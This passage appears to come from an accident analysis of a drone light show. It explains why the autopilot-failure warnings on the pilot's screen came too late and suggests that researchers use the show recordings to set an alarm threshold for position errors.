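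Red boxes, which indicate autopilot failures, may be a clearer warning. The pilot had never seen more than one such failure at a time before the accident, when there were about ten. But the first red box appeared more than a minute after the first position errors, when the drones were already colliding, so the warning would have come too late.

The operator's checklist requires pilots to record the screen at every show. If the operator has kept the recordings, researchers could count the blue boxes on successful flights and compare the counts with the wind speed. They could then work out how many position errors should trigger an alarm, and how many successful shows that alarm would have stopped.
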